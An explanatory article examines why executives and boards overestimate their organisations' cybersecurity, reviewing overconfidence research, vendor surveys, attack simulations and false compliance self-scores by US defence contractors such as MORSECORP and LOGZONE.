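# Why leaders overestimate the security of their own technology, and what corrects it

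## What does it mean to overestimate a security posture?

To overestimate a security posture is to believe that an organisation's computer systems withstand attack better than they do. Security posture means how well those systems can prevent, detect and recover from attack at a given time. The glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines security as a condition that results from protective measures, which include deterrence, detection and recovery as well as prevention. A company whose staff notice an intruder within the hour and restore everything from clean copies by evening may have a better posture than one with stronger outer defences and no working backups. Posture can also worsen even if nobody changes the systems, because attackers learn of new flaws in software installed years ago.

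A control is a safeguard, either technical, such as a login check that asks for a code from the user's phone, or procedural, such as a manager's monthly review of who has access to the payroll. A finding is a specific weakness that staff, an auditor or a tester has reported, such as forty old accounts that still let people in with a password alone. A manager who tells the board that the login check exists is right, but an intruder who steals one of those forty passwords can log in without a code. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft guide for people who test controls, says that assessors should establish whether staff have implemented a control correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome, rather than treat the work as checklists and paperwork. A leader who knows only that a control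 exists can easily assume that it meets all three criteria.

### Who sees what

Engineers configure and repair the systems, and are usually the first to find a weakness. The chief information security officer (CISO) decides which weaknesses to fix with the money available and which to report upwards. The chief executive and the other senior managers set the security budget and accept the risks that remain. The board of directors oversees these managers but does not run the company.

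Internal auditors and outside assessors also check this work. Internal auditors are employees who examine controls and can normally report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine cannot hide the results. Outside assessors include auditors who certify an organisation against a standard and testers it hires to break into its systems. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a procedure for managing security risk, the organisation fixes weaknesses the assessors report and writes a plan with milestones for those that remain.

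Directors have the least direct access to evidence about security. In *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making*, Modi, Kuzminykh and Ghita (2023) reviewed 29 academic and industry publications. They concluded that boards are accountable for cyber risk but depend on managers and technical teams for their information, much of it in language that directors struggle to use. A board's belief about security is therefore second-hand, and it can be badly wrong even when every director reasons well from the information provided.

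### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists distinguish three errors that people usually call overconfidence, and a leader can make one without the others. The definitions here come from Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Overestimating means believing that one's performance is better than it is. If a chief executive believes that 95 of every 100 company servers have the latest security updates, but a scan finds the updates on only 80, the executive has overestimated by 15 servers in every 100.

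Overplacement means believing that one is better than one's peers when one is not, or better by more than the facts allow. Suppose the same chief executive thinks that a typical rival has updated 80 servers in every 100, and the true figure is 85. Moore and Healy's measure subtracts the real lead from the believed lead:

(95 − 80) − (80 − 85) = 20

The believed lead is 15 servers and the real lead is minus 5, so the overplacement is 20. Subtracting the real lead matters because some organisations are better than their peers and are not mistaken to believe it.

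Overprecision means being surer of a belief than the evidence allows. A CISO might be 90 per cent sure that the company could restore its billing system in four to six hours. If the true figure falls outside such ranges far more often than one time in ten, the CISO is overprecise. A drill that finishes in two hours counts against the range as much as one that takes eleven.

These errors can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes of varying difficulty. On the hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average and thought they had scored 1.50, yet they believed they had done worse than others. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64, yet they believed they had done better than others. Earlier research had found the same pattern in how people compare themselves with others. A survey in which most executives rate their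 company above its competitors is therefore not evidence that they overestimate its defences in absolute terms.

Moore and Healy explain how people can overestimate themselves without being vain. People begin with an expectation, receive an imperfect signal of how they did, and settle on an estimate somewhere between the two. They therefore overestimate results that are worse than they expected and underestimate results that are better. They have even less information about other people, so those estimates stay closer to the starting expectation. A director who assumes that the company's defences are about average, and then hears only weak evidence that they are poor, would overestimate them for the same reason. Moore and Healy studied trivia quizzes, which are very different from boardroom decisions, but if the same mechanism operates in both, clearer information should help more than appeals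 to humility.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. As *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines it, 80 per cent of the statements to which a person assigns an 80 per cent chance should turn out true in the long run. If only 70 per cent do, the person is overconfident, and if 95 per cent do, underconfident. The paper's example statements include "Our alarm system is foolproof."

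Suppose a CISO reviews ten controls and is 90 per cent confident that each one works. Testers then find that six do. The CISO's overconfidence is 30 percentage points, the difference between 90 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy.

One failure among the ten controls would have been consistent with 90 per cent confidence, but four failed. If each control had a 90 per cent chance of working and they failed independently, four or more would have failed only about 1.3 per cent of the time. However, controls in one organisation share administrators, software and budgets, so a single mistake can disable several at once. This makes the four failures weaker evidence of bad judgement than they would be if the controls were independent.

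The example also does not distinguish between two of the errors defined above, overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy point out that the two are the same when people rate their confidence item by item, because someone who is too sure of each control expects too many of them to work. To tell them apart, an interviewer can ask the CISO how many of the ten controls work, and then how sure the CISO is of that total.

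Most people's confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, participants gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98 per cent sure contained the true value, but the value fell outside 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters did much better. They had put probabilities on their forecasts daily for years, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest, but could not show, that this practice explains their skill. Forecasters learn by the next evening whether it rained, while a CISO who vouches for a control may wait years for an attacker to try it.

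### Belief, reassurance and deception

Overconfidence concerns what leaders believe, which may differ from what they say in a survey. An executive who tells a pollster or a customer that the company's defences are strong may believe it. She may instead have doubts or no firm view and say it to keep customers and staff calm, or she may know it is false.

A leader who overstates security makes an error of judgement only if she sincerely believes the claim. The remedy depends on whether she believes it, doubts it or knows it is false. An independent test can correct a mistaken belief if the result reaches the person who holds it. An executive who already doubts the claim will learn little from the same test. She needs a setting where she risks less by being candid, such as a private session with the board, and listeners who ask for evidence. The usual defences against a known falsehood are outside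 verification and legal penalties.

American law draws similar lines. *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a 2015 US Supreme Court case about statements to investors. The Court held that a pure statement of opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it later proves wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker did not sincerely hold it, or if it omits important facts about what the company knew or how it had inquired, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from it.

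In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), a dispute over pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court considered what counts as knowledge under the False Claims Act, the statute against false claims for government money. It held that the test is what the defendant actually knew and believed, though deliberate ignorance or recklessness also suffices. This standard covers a leader who suspects a bad answer and deliberately avoids asking, which falls between honest error and lying.

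Outsiders can seldom tell which of these they are seeing. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds, which had disclosed a major cyberattack against it in 2020, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) recounts that the charges against Brown included securities fraud, and that the SEC alleged his internal risk assessments conflicted with the company's public disclosures. The SEC never proved this. It later acknowledged that SolarWinds did implement practices described in its public security statement, including password rules and penetration testing, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In November 2025 the SEC moved to drop the rest of the case. A company's internal criticism can be frank while its public statement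 is accurate as far as it goes, and a mismatch between the two does not show what anyone believed.

### Why security is hard to judge from the top

Executives can count sales and output, but an uneventful year can result from either good security or good luck. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a breach shows a system was insecure, while no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. He reports using a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password was strong.

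Attackers also choose their route after the defenders have chosen their defences. An organisation can set a goal against each attack it expects and verify that it has met every goal, but Herley notes that an attacker may still get in by a method the organisation did not list. Even mathematical proof has this limit. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that information could pass through its storage only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, Spectre, a newly discovered flaw in the underlying processor, violated that property.

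Nobody can observe security directly, so leaders often look at compliance instead, which means meeting the requirements of a standard or a law and can be audited line by line. But auditors certified the American retailer Target against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and in November it suffered a massive data breach. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites that case and asks what could go wrong in an organisation that followed its standard to the letter. The researchers read three US standards line by line, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and identified 148 security concerns. Four compliance experts assessed 49 of these, confirming 36 from experience, calling 10 plausible and rejecting three. The researchers had favoured riskier concerns when they picked the 49, so experts might confirm a smaller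 share of the other 99.

People who work under such rules describe the same gap. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 professionals who write, apply or audit the American grid standards. All valued the standards as a baseline, but sixteen said that detailed rules go out of date unless regulators update them often, and can then lead to insecure practice. One pointed to password requirements that exclude the long, simple passphrases that specialists now prefer. An organisation with good defences can also fail an audit. Another participant complained that a utility whose routine patching is 99.9 per cent effective is still non-compliant.

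Compliance is still informative. Cyentia's *The State of Noncompliance in Cyber Risk Management*, an industry report, found that organisations that failed more compliance checks also had more high-risk security findings per machine. A poor compliance record is therefore a fair warning, but a clean one doesn't rule out flaws that the standard doesn't cover.

### What a claim of overestimation requires

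Showing that a leader overestimates a security posture requires a record of what the leader believed and an independent measurement of the same thing. A measurement is independent if the people who make it do not answer to that leader.

Studies often provide only half of this evidence. Vrhovec and Markelj (2024), in *We need to aim at the top*, surveyed 283 security decision-makers in Slovenia and found many of them unfamiliar with common threats and safeguards. That lack of knowledge is worrying, but without measuring the organisations' defences, the survey cannot show that anyone overrated them. A breach alone does not prove overestimation either, because a board that put the chance of a serious attack at one in ten and then suffered one may have judged the risk correctly.

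The belief and the measurement must also match. Confidence that a company could survive a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its data and demand payment, is a belief about recovery, and a scan for missing updates does not test it. Testing systems that the company acquired in a June merger reveals little about whether a belief from January was accurate. Herley's argument implies that critics cannot measure a belief against the warning that a breach will come some day, because no number of years without a breach could refute that warning. The belief has to concern something that a test could contradict by a known date. For instance, a drill this quarter could disprove the belief that the company can restore its payroll system within 24 hours.

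## How far apart are leaders' confidence and measured performance?

Nobody can yet say reliably how large this gap is. Executives often express more confidence than the managers below them, and security staff have done badly in some simulated attacks. But researchers have almost never measured both confidence and performance for the same people and the same systems. Companies that sell security products, training or advice also paid for most of the studies, and evidence of a large gap helps them sell.

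### Surveys that compare ranks

The most common evidence, and the weakest, compares how people at different levels rate their organisation's security. Bitdefender, which sells security software, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in 2025 and describes the survey in *The Cybersecurity Perception Gap*. Its "C-level" respondents were CISOs and chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run IT. VikingCloud, which sells security and compliance services, compared security executives with frontline security managers in a 2024 press release, *C-Suite Cyber Leaders are 1.6x More Likely than Frontline Managers to Rate...* It surveyed nearly 170 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *VikingCloud Report Reveals Underreporting of Cyber Incidents and Growing Threat Landscape* (2024).

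EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on security, commissioned an online survey of 800 US executives in December 2024 and January 2025. EY's *How the C-suite disconnect is leaving organizations exposed* compares 300 chief information security officers (CISOs) with 500 other executives who make security decisions, such as finance and operations chiefs.

| Survey | What respondents said | Share of each group |
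|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, 2025 | "Very confident" in managing cyber risk | C-level 45%, mid-level managers 19% |
| VikingCloud, 2024 | The security posture is mature | C-level 74%, frontline managers 29% |
| VikingCloud, 2024 | Confident in the security posture | C-level 81%, frontline managers 66% |
| EY, 2025 | Worried that threats are more advanced than defences | CISOs 66%, other executives 56% |

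Chance alone probably does not explain these differences. EY's ten-point difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about seven points. If half of VikingCloud's respondents were executives, the margin for its survey would be about 13 points, well below the 45-point difference on maturity but only just below the 15-point difference on confidence. These calculations assume random samples, which surveys of executives rarely achieve.

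The size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is worded. In VikingCloud's survey, leaders and managers differed three times as much on maturity as on confidence. Most managers were confident in their organisation's posture, yet few called it mature. They may have taken "mature" to mean formal, well-documented processes, which a capable team can lack. In Bitdefender's survey, 93 per cent of all respondents were at least somewhat confident, so the ranks differed mainly in how confident they were. VikingCloud's headline ratio is hard to reconcile with its maturity figures, since 74 divided by 29 is about 2.6, not 1.6.

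The 2026 editions do not settle the question. Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) reports a survey of 1,201 people, half of them managers and half practitioners, but does not repeat the "very confident" comparison. In the nearest result, 57.8 per cent of managers and 45.9 per cent of practitioners said they could see all the AI tools that employees use, with or without permission. A network scan could test that claim, but Bitdefender reports only what people said. EY's (2026) survey covered 500 security leaders and no other executives, so it cannot show whether the two groups still disagree.

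### Why disagreement does not show who is right

VikingCloud's 2024 survey does not show whether executives overrate their organisations' security, because it has no independent assessment to compare with their answers. In the survey, 74 per cent of executives and 29 per cent of managers rated their organisation's security as mature. If independent assessors had judged half of the organisations mature, the executives would have overrated their security by 24 percentage points and the managers would have underrated it by 21. If the assessors had judged 80 per cent mature, both groups would have underrated it.

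Bitdefender asks whether one view is more valid than the other, and its staff suggest that executives and managers might each see something the other misses. Sean Nikkel says that a company that buys another inherits old systems and forgotten software, which frontline staff find before executives do. Nick Jackson notes that a business may have knowingly accepted a risk that worries its managers. An executive who knows of that decision might be calmer than a manager who does not, even if they agree about the weakness.

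The two groups may also work for different companies, since none of these surveys reports pairing an executive with a manager from the same organisation. If the executives came from larger, better-funded companies, they could be more confident simply because their defences were better. In EY's survey, 47 per cent of CISOs said that an insider had caused a security incident at their organisation in the previous three years, against 31 per cent of other executives. Some executives may have been unaware of incidents at their own companies, or more incidents may have happened at the CISOs' companies.

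In TechRadar's *The alarming gap between perception and reality in the corner office*, VikingCloud's chief product officer sides with the managers, calling them "more attuned to the actual threat" and citing more than a billion records stolen in the first half of 2024. That total shows that many organisations had weak defences, but not whether the 170 people surveyed worked for them.

### Evidence that points the other way

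The following year, VikingCloud surveyed 200 security leaders in the same three countries for *The 2025 Cyber Threat Landscape Report* (2025). This time, executives were more pessimistic than managers, with 43 per cent of C-level leaders saying that modern cybercriminals were more advanced than their own teams, compared with 12 per cent of managers.

A year earlier, nearly 60 per cent of managers had said that attackers were more advanced. Security teams are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so the change more probably reflects different respondents or different wording. The 2025 managers were, however, more likely than executives to say that attacks had become more frequent and that one had succeeded in the past year. The company sided with the more pessimistic group both times, concluding in 2024 that confident executives were out of touch with their managers and in 2025 that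 executives saw a danger that their managers missed.

CISOs' confidence varies between surveys. In Bitdefender's, C-level security and IT chiefs were more confident than the managers below them, while in EY's, CISOs were more worried than other executives. This may be because confidence rises with distance from the daily work, and CISOs are further from it than engineers but closer than other executives. But more than half of the other executives in EY's survey were also worried, so it is too simple to describe leaders as complacent and specialists as anxious. The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries in 2025, and the headline result in Security Today's *Survey* (2025) was that 58 per cent of organisations were unprepared for a cyberattack.

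Security staff might overstate danger to win funding. In EY's survey, 63 per cent of CISOs said they struggled to persuade other leaders to prioritise security spending. A CISO who argues all year that the company is in danger may say the same in a survey, even though the answer will not affect her budget. Security staff also have reasons to understate danger. A CISO who calls the defences poor is criticising her own work, and executives in the study by Flostrand and colleagues, discussed below, said they felt they had to reassure their boards. If the budget motive dominated, Bitdefender's security chiefs would probably not have been so much more confident than their managers. These surveys did not measure how secure the organisations really were, so they cannot show how much anyone exaggerated.

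### Confidence without a check

Some surveys ask about practice as well as confidence. SecurityWorldMarket's *Businesses believe their IT is more secure than it really is* reports a 2026 survey of 750 security professionals in Europe and the United States, commissioned by the security company Horizon3.ai. Of the CISOs, 93 per cent said they could show that they had taken "reasonable, validated steps" against a breach. Only 30 per cent said their organisation fixed weaknesses and then tested whether the risk was gone. Nearly half only reran a vulnerability scanner after installing the fix. While 96 per cent believed their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, could spot an intruder, only 26 per cent used red-team exercises or penetration tests to check.

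If the same CISOs answered both of the first two questions, at least 63 per cent of them claimed to have validated steps but did not test their fixes in this way. This is stronger evidence than a difference between ranks, because it compares a person's confidence with their grounds for it. It suggests overprecision, but the survey does not establish the claim in the article's title, because an untested fix may still work.

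Kroll (2026), a consultancy that sells incident response, also claims there is a gap between perceived preparedness and "actual capability". It commissioned a survey of 1,000 security decision-makers in ten countries, and 72 per cent believed their organisation could respond to an incident within 1 to 24 hours. Kroll contrasts this with figures from the security company CrowdStrike, which put the average time attackers need to spread beyond their first foothold at 29 minutes. A response within a day may therefore be too slow, but CrowdStrike's figures cannot contradict the respondents, who were estimating their own organisation's speed, not the attackers'.

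### Exercises with a score

Simulated attacks measure performance directly, which surveys do not. Blythe and Cavalencia's *Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (2025), from the training company Immersive, describes a ransomware exercise called Orchid Corp that tested 187 professionals in 11 drills. The drills took place in nine cities, according to Immersive's *2025 Cyber Workforce Report* (2025). Participants got 22 per cent of their decisions right and took an average of 29 hours to contain the attack. Their average confidence was 60 per cent, according to Briefly's *Overconfidence blamed as teams stumble through cyber sims*, a summary of a story in The Register.

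If participants meant that 60 per cent of their decisions were right, they were overconfident by 38 percentage points. But someone who ticks three on a five-point confidence scale also scores 60 per cent, and may mean only that he feels moderately sure. The 22 per cent accuracy figure also depends on how strictly Immersive marked the answers. If each decision had four options and only the best one counted, random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the low result could reflect harsh marking as well as poor judgement.

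The gap between confidence and performance also depends on the difficulty of the exercise. Immersive says that experienced staff reached roughly 80 per cent accuracy in its classic incident-response labs. A participant with 60 per cent confidence would be badly overconfident in the Orchid Corp drill but underconfident in those labs. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, people likewise overestimated their scores when the questions were hard. A single difficult exercise therefore cannot show how overconfident security staff are in general.

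In its publicity, Immersive makes a more dramatic comparison, saying that 94 per cent of organisations believe they can handle a major incident, yet accuracy is 22 per cent. The 94 per cent comes from a separate Osterman Research survey of 500 security leaders and practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those respondents were judging their own organisations, while the drill participants faced an invented crisis. The report usually attributes the 22 per cent to the crisis drills, but in one place attributes it to a separate technical exercise with 29 organisations.

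The report makes another doubtful comparison, between the 94 per cent of respondents who called their readiness programme mature to some degree and resilience scores that have stayed flat. Flat scores can still be high, so they do not contradict the respondents. A less prominent result may be more useful. On Immersive's training platform, average confidence was about 42.5 per cent whether participants had given an "OK", a "good" or a "great" answer. If that is right, their confidence did not help them tell their better decisions from their acceptable ones. The comparison leaves out bad answers, where confidence might have been lower.

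SimSpace, which sells simulated networks for training and testing, published a similar comparison in *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026). Gatepoint Research surveyed 93 people for it between December 2025 and March 2026. SimSpace calls them "CISOs and senior security leaders", but only 21 per cent were CISOs or CIOs, and 42 per cent were directors (senior managers, not board members). SimSpace reports that 78 per cent had high confidence in their defences, and elsewhere that 77 per cent had high confidence in their AI-assisted security operations.

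SimSpace measures performance with its own readiness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and represents the proportion of simulated attack activity that a team correctly detects, investigates and acts on. Its publicity contrasts the 78 per cent confidence with "actual performance" of 30 per cent. However, the scores come from SimSpace's customers, who were not matched to the survey respondents. The two percentages also measure different things, namely the share of people who were confident and the share of attack activity that teams handled correctly.

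A score of 0.30 is also near the bottom of the range. SimSpace fitted a curve to its customers' results, in which *n* is the number of exercises a team has done:

score = 0.1434 × ln(*n*) + 0.4761

The curve rises from about 0.48 for a team's first exercise to about 0.81 for its tenth, so a confident leader whose team had practised ten times might be right. The curve may overstate the benefit of practice, because teams learn what SimSpace's exercises are like, and those that return ten times may be unusually committed.

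In its one comparison of teams' self-ratings with their performance, SimSpace reports that teams which rated their maturity similarly could score very differently in their first exercises, and gives five teams as examples. If so, a team's self-rating is a poor guide to its score. But teams could be overrating or underrating themselves, and a single organisation's results also varied by about 10 to 25 percentage points from one exercise to the next. Five teams are too few to tell whether the differences in score came from poor self-knowledge or from that variation.

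### Small organisations in Iceland and Israel

*Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen, 2026) reports a survey carried out by the University of Iceland in August and September 2025, with some European Union funding and no vendor money. The university contacted 693 organisations, including 52 that run critical infrastructure, and asked for the person in charge of security. It received 130 responses, 83 per cent of them from people in senior or leadership positions.

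Most respondents felt protected against every listed type of attack. For ransomware, 23.5 per cent felt adequately protected to a great extent and 47.8 per cent to some extent. Yet 23 per cent said their organisation had suffered a security incident in the past year, and 37 per cent said it had never had a security audit. Cicenaitė and colleagues conclude that many organisations have a false sense of security.

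That conclusion goes further than the figures allow, because the paper does not show whether the organisations that felt protected were the ones with incidents. About 29 per cent of respondents did not claim even some protection against ransomware, and in principle all the incidents could have happened at their organisations. Some incidents may also have been small. A company that stops a phishing attack after one employee clicks on a link has some reason to feel protected "to some extent", which was the most common answer.

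The audit figure is more informative because it shows that some respondents were confident without any formal check. While 71 per cent felt protected against ransomware, 37 per cent never had audits, so at least roughly 8 per cent must have been in both groups. Like the CISOs in the Horizon3.ai survey, they may have been right, but they had little way of knowing. Cicenaitė and colleagues plan to analyse next how such factors relate to incidents.

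Interviews can reveal which belief is mistaken. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Heller and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 21 decision-makers at small and medium businesses in Israel and surveyed 322. Interviewees tended to believe that anything they stored with a cloud provider was backed up and secure, and most did not care to understand the details. One, a consultant, said that customers did not know their options even when they could negotiate the backup terms. A business could check this belief by reading its contract and trying to restore a file. The researchers did not run such checks, and they warn that decision-makers may have overstated their security to make their businesses look good.

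### Leaders who rate themselves above their peers

The evidence so far has mostly concerned overestimation. Flostrand, Park and colleagues (2025) instead studied overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than one's peers. Their three-page, peer-reviewed article, *The Case for Lean Cybersecurity Leadership*, appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review.

They recruited 34 executives responsible for managing cyber risk, including CIOs, CISOs and chief technology officers, from small and large organisations in the public and private sectors. They used the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so that their views converge. The questions covered eight kinds of attack:

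- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it stops working
- theft of strategic data
- theft of personal data
- sabotage and ransomware
- phishing and spoofing, in which attackers pose as someone trustworthy
- business email compromise, in which they misuse or imitate a company's email accounts
- viruses and other malicious software
- long cons and attacks by insiders

The executives rated how much harm each kind could do, how well equipped their own organisation was to handle it, and how well equipped they expected competitors and other peers to be. The researchers then interviewed some of the executives about the results.

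The executives considered themselves better equipped than their peers to handle all eight threats. This feeling of superiority grew with the severity of the threat, and was stronger for a major ransomware attack, for example, than for milder threats. Flostrand and colleagues say there was no evidence that the executives were more skilled or experienced in handling such threats.

The researchers offer two explanations. Some participants suggested that leaders hide their real concerns when they speak to superiors and the board. One said, "You need to project confidence". The researchers themselves suspect that companies talk about severe threats more often, and that leaders become more confident the more they talk. If the participants are right, the ratings may partly reflect leaders' habit of reassuring others rather than what they believe.

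Thirty-four executives are enough to detect a strong tendency to rate oneself above one's peers. If executives were equally likely to rate themselves above or below their peers, and answered independently, 24 or more of the 34 would rate themselves above their peers in only about one in 80 studies. But the Delphi method encourages people to move towards the group's view, so their final answers are not independent. The sample is also too small to estimate how common the tendency is. Even with a random sample of this size, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of 17 points either way. The article includes neither the ratings nor a significance test, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were.

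The link with severity is less certain because it depends on eight kinds of attack as well as 34 people. If the researchers averaged the answers for each kind and compared severity with superiority, they would need a correlation of at least 0.71 to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The categories also overlap, since ransomware is a kind of malicious software and business email compromise often begins with phishing.

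The researchers also did not test anyone's defences, so they could not compare the organisations' real lead over their peers with the lead executives believed they had. If the 34 organisations were representative of their peers, their real lead would average zero, and a large believed lead would be overplacement even without a technical test. But executives who agree to take part in security research may come from organisations that are better prepared than most.

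Moore and Healy's work suggests another reason why the difference might grow with the severity of the threat. Companies probably spend most on the threats they fear most. An executive sees that spending at her own company but not at its rivals, so she rates her own defences highly and assumes that the rivals are about average. She would then rate her company furthest above its rivals on the most serious threats, even if she were not vain and had never talked herself into confidence. We cannot tell this explanation from the other two using the ratings alone.

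Flostrand and colleagues also report that leaders overrate themselves relative to their own staff, and that extra layers of management blur who is responsible for security. They recommend that most small and medium-sized organisations put one executive in charge of security, and that companies share anonymous data about attacks to compare their performance. The findings support the second proposal more directly, because the executives lacked good information about their peers. To support the first, the researchers would need to show that organisations with fewer security executives are less overconfident, and they report no such comparison.

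### The missing study

None of these researchers asked leaders to predict how their own systems would do in an independent test and then ran the test. Red teams, authorised testers who imitate real attackers, already run such tests, and government assessors recheck some of the compliance scores that defence contractors give themselves. Neither process requires leaders to record a prediction first.

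A study could measure both confidence and performance by collecting predictions before a security test. At each organisation, the chief executive, the CISO and a frontline manager would separately estimate the chance of specific results, such as staff noticing the testers within 24 hours or the company restoring its payroll system within a day. Someone outside the organisation would hold the estimates, and testers who did not report to any of the three would run the test.

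Unlike the surveys, the study could show which rank judged better, because all three people would forecast the same event. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the chief executive gives a 90 per cent chance that staff will notice the testers, the manager gives 50 per cent, and nobody notices. The chief executive scores 0.81 and the manager 0.25. Because a good forecaster can be unlucky in a single test, the researchers would average the scores over many organisations.

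If leaders on average gave an 80 per cent chance of success but the true success rate were 60 per cent, the study would need to test about 40 organisations once each to have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the true rate were 70 per cent, it would need about 140 organisations. Training companies such as Immersive and SimSpace could run a simpler version by asking each customer's executives to predict their team's score before the next exercise.

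## How accurate are the compliance scores that organisations give themselves?

Some self-assigned scores are wrong by more than 200 points on a scale that spans 313, but it is unclear how common such errors are. The main evidence comes from American defence contractors, which score their own compliance and file the score with the government, and outsiders sometimes check it. Such a score is a self-attestation, an organisation's own statement that it meets a security requirement. It comes closer than any survey to recording what an organisation believes about its security in a form that can be tested.

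A company that holds sensitive but unclassified information for the US Department of Defense (DoD), such as technical data with military uses, must meet 110 security requirements in a NIST standard. It scores its own compliance and reports the score in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a DoD database, so people usually call it an SPRS score.

### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet. It loses five points if the failure could let an attacker exploit the network widely or steal sensitive data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. Suppose a company fails four five-point requirements, three three-point requirements and ten one-point requirements:

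110 − (4 × 5) − (3 × 3) − (10 × 1) = 71

Scores range from 110 down to −203, which is the score of a company that fails everything. A company that scores zero has lost 110 of the 313 possible points, about a third, so it has still done some of what is required.

Very different companies can get the same score. A contractor could score 71 with nine failures, most of them serious, or with 39 minor ones. The method also gives almost no credit for partial work. A company that closes most of its disused accounts but forgets a few has not met the requirement to close them, though a generous manager might mark it as met. Honest people can disagree about such cases, but each disagreement changes the score by at most five points.

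### From 104 to −142

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its security. The company admitted these facts when it settled, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

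A score of 104 means the company lost six points, perhaps by failing two three-point requirements. A score of −142 means it lost 252 of a possible 313. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, it must have failed at least 51. The 246-point gap between the two scores is far too large to be explained by a few strict readings of the rules.

MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023, although its defences could also have worsened in the 18 months between the scores. The missing controls included some whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network. The company had also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the required security standard.

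The admitted facts do not show what anyone at MORSECORP believed in January 2021. Its managers might have misread the requirements, counted planned work as finished or known that the score was false. The company had no consolidated written security plan for its systems until that month, so whoever calculated the score may have had little to work from. The government alleged that the company knew it was not complying when it claimed payment, but the case was settled, so no court ruled on that allegation.

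MORSECORP's score may therefore have been an honest mistake until July 2022, but that is hard to believe for long afterwards. A company might reasonably spend a few weeks checking a consultant's work, but MORSECORP left the government with the old score of 104 for another eleven months. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the False Claims Act case, which began with a whistleblower's lawsuit.

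The gap was even wider at LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Huntsville, Alabama. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The 280-point difference is almost nine-tenths of the range of possible scores. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the government alleged that LOGZONE knowingly failed to comply. LOGZONE did not admit liability, and no court has ruled on it. The two scores are more than two years apart and do not establish whether the company lied, guessed or misunderstood.

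Both cases became public because the government pursued them, and prosecutors have good reason to choose contractors with enormous discrepancies. These cases show how wrong a self-score can be, but a typical score may be much more accurate.

### What government auditors found

The DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has audited contractors that nobody had accused of fraud. For the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), its auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contracts had expired or the contractors did not hold the relevant information on their own networks. They assessed the other nine and returned to a tenth, from an earlier audit, to see whether it had fixed its weaknesses.

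The auditors found deficiencies at all nine, including missing login checks, weak passwords and unfixed software flaws. The nine were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would suggest that at least 70 per cent of such contractors had some deficiency. Even a company that misses a single one-point requirement counts as deficient, though it still scores 109.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) gives a better idea of how much was wrong, because it examined ten academic and research contractors and counted the failures for each control.

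| Weakness | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Information on removable media, such as USB drives, not protected | 5 |
| Extra login check or strong passwords not enforced | 4 |
| Inactive accounts left open | 4 |
| Known flaws not found or fixed in time | 3 |
| Workstations not encrypted | 2 |
| Physical security controls missing | 2 |
| Network traffic not monitored or scanned for viruses | 1 |
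| No incident response plan | 1 |

Every contractor had at least one weakness, but the table shows 22 failures out of a possible 80, so on average the contractors avoided almost three-quarters of these weaknesses. That is far from both a perfect record and LOGZONE's score of −170.

The auditors' interviews give some idea of how people come to believe a weak control is good enough. One contractor had switched off its firewall's logs and alerts. Its administrator said that few people had access to the project and that he trusted them, but without the logs he was unlikely to find out if that trust was misplaced.

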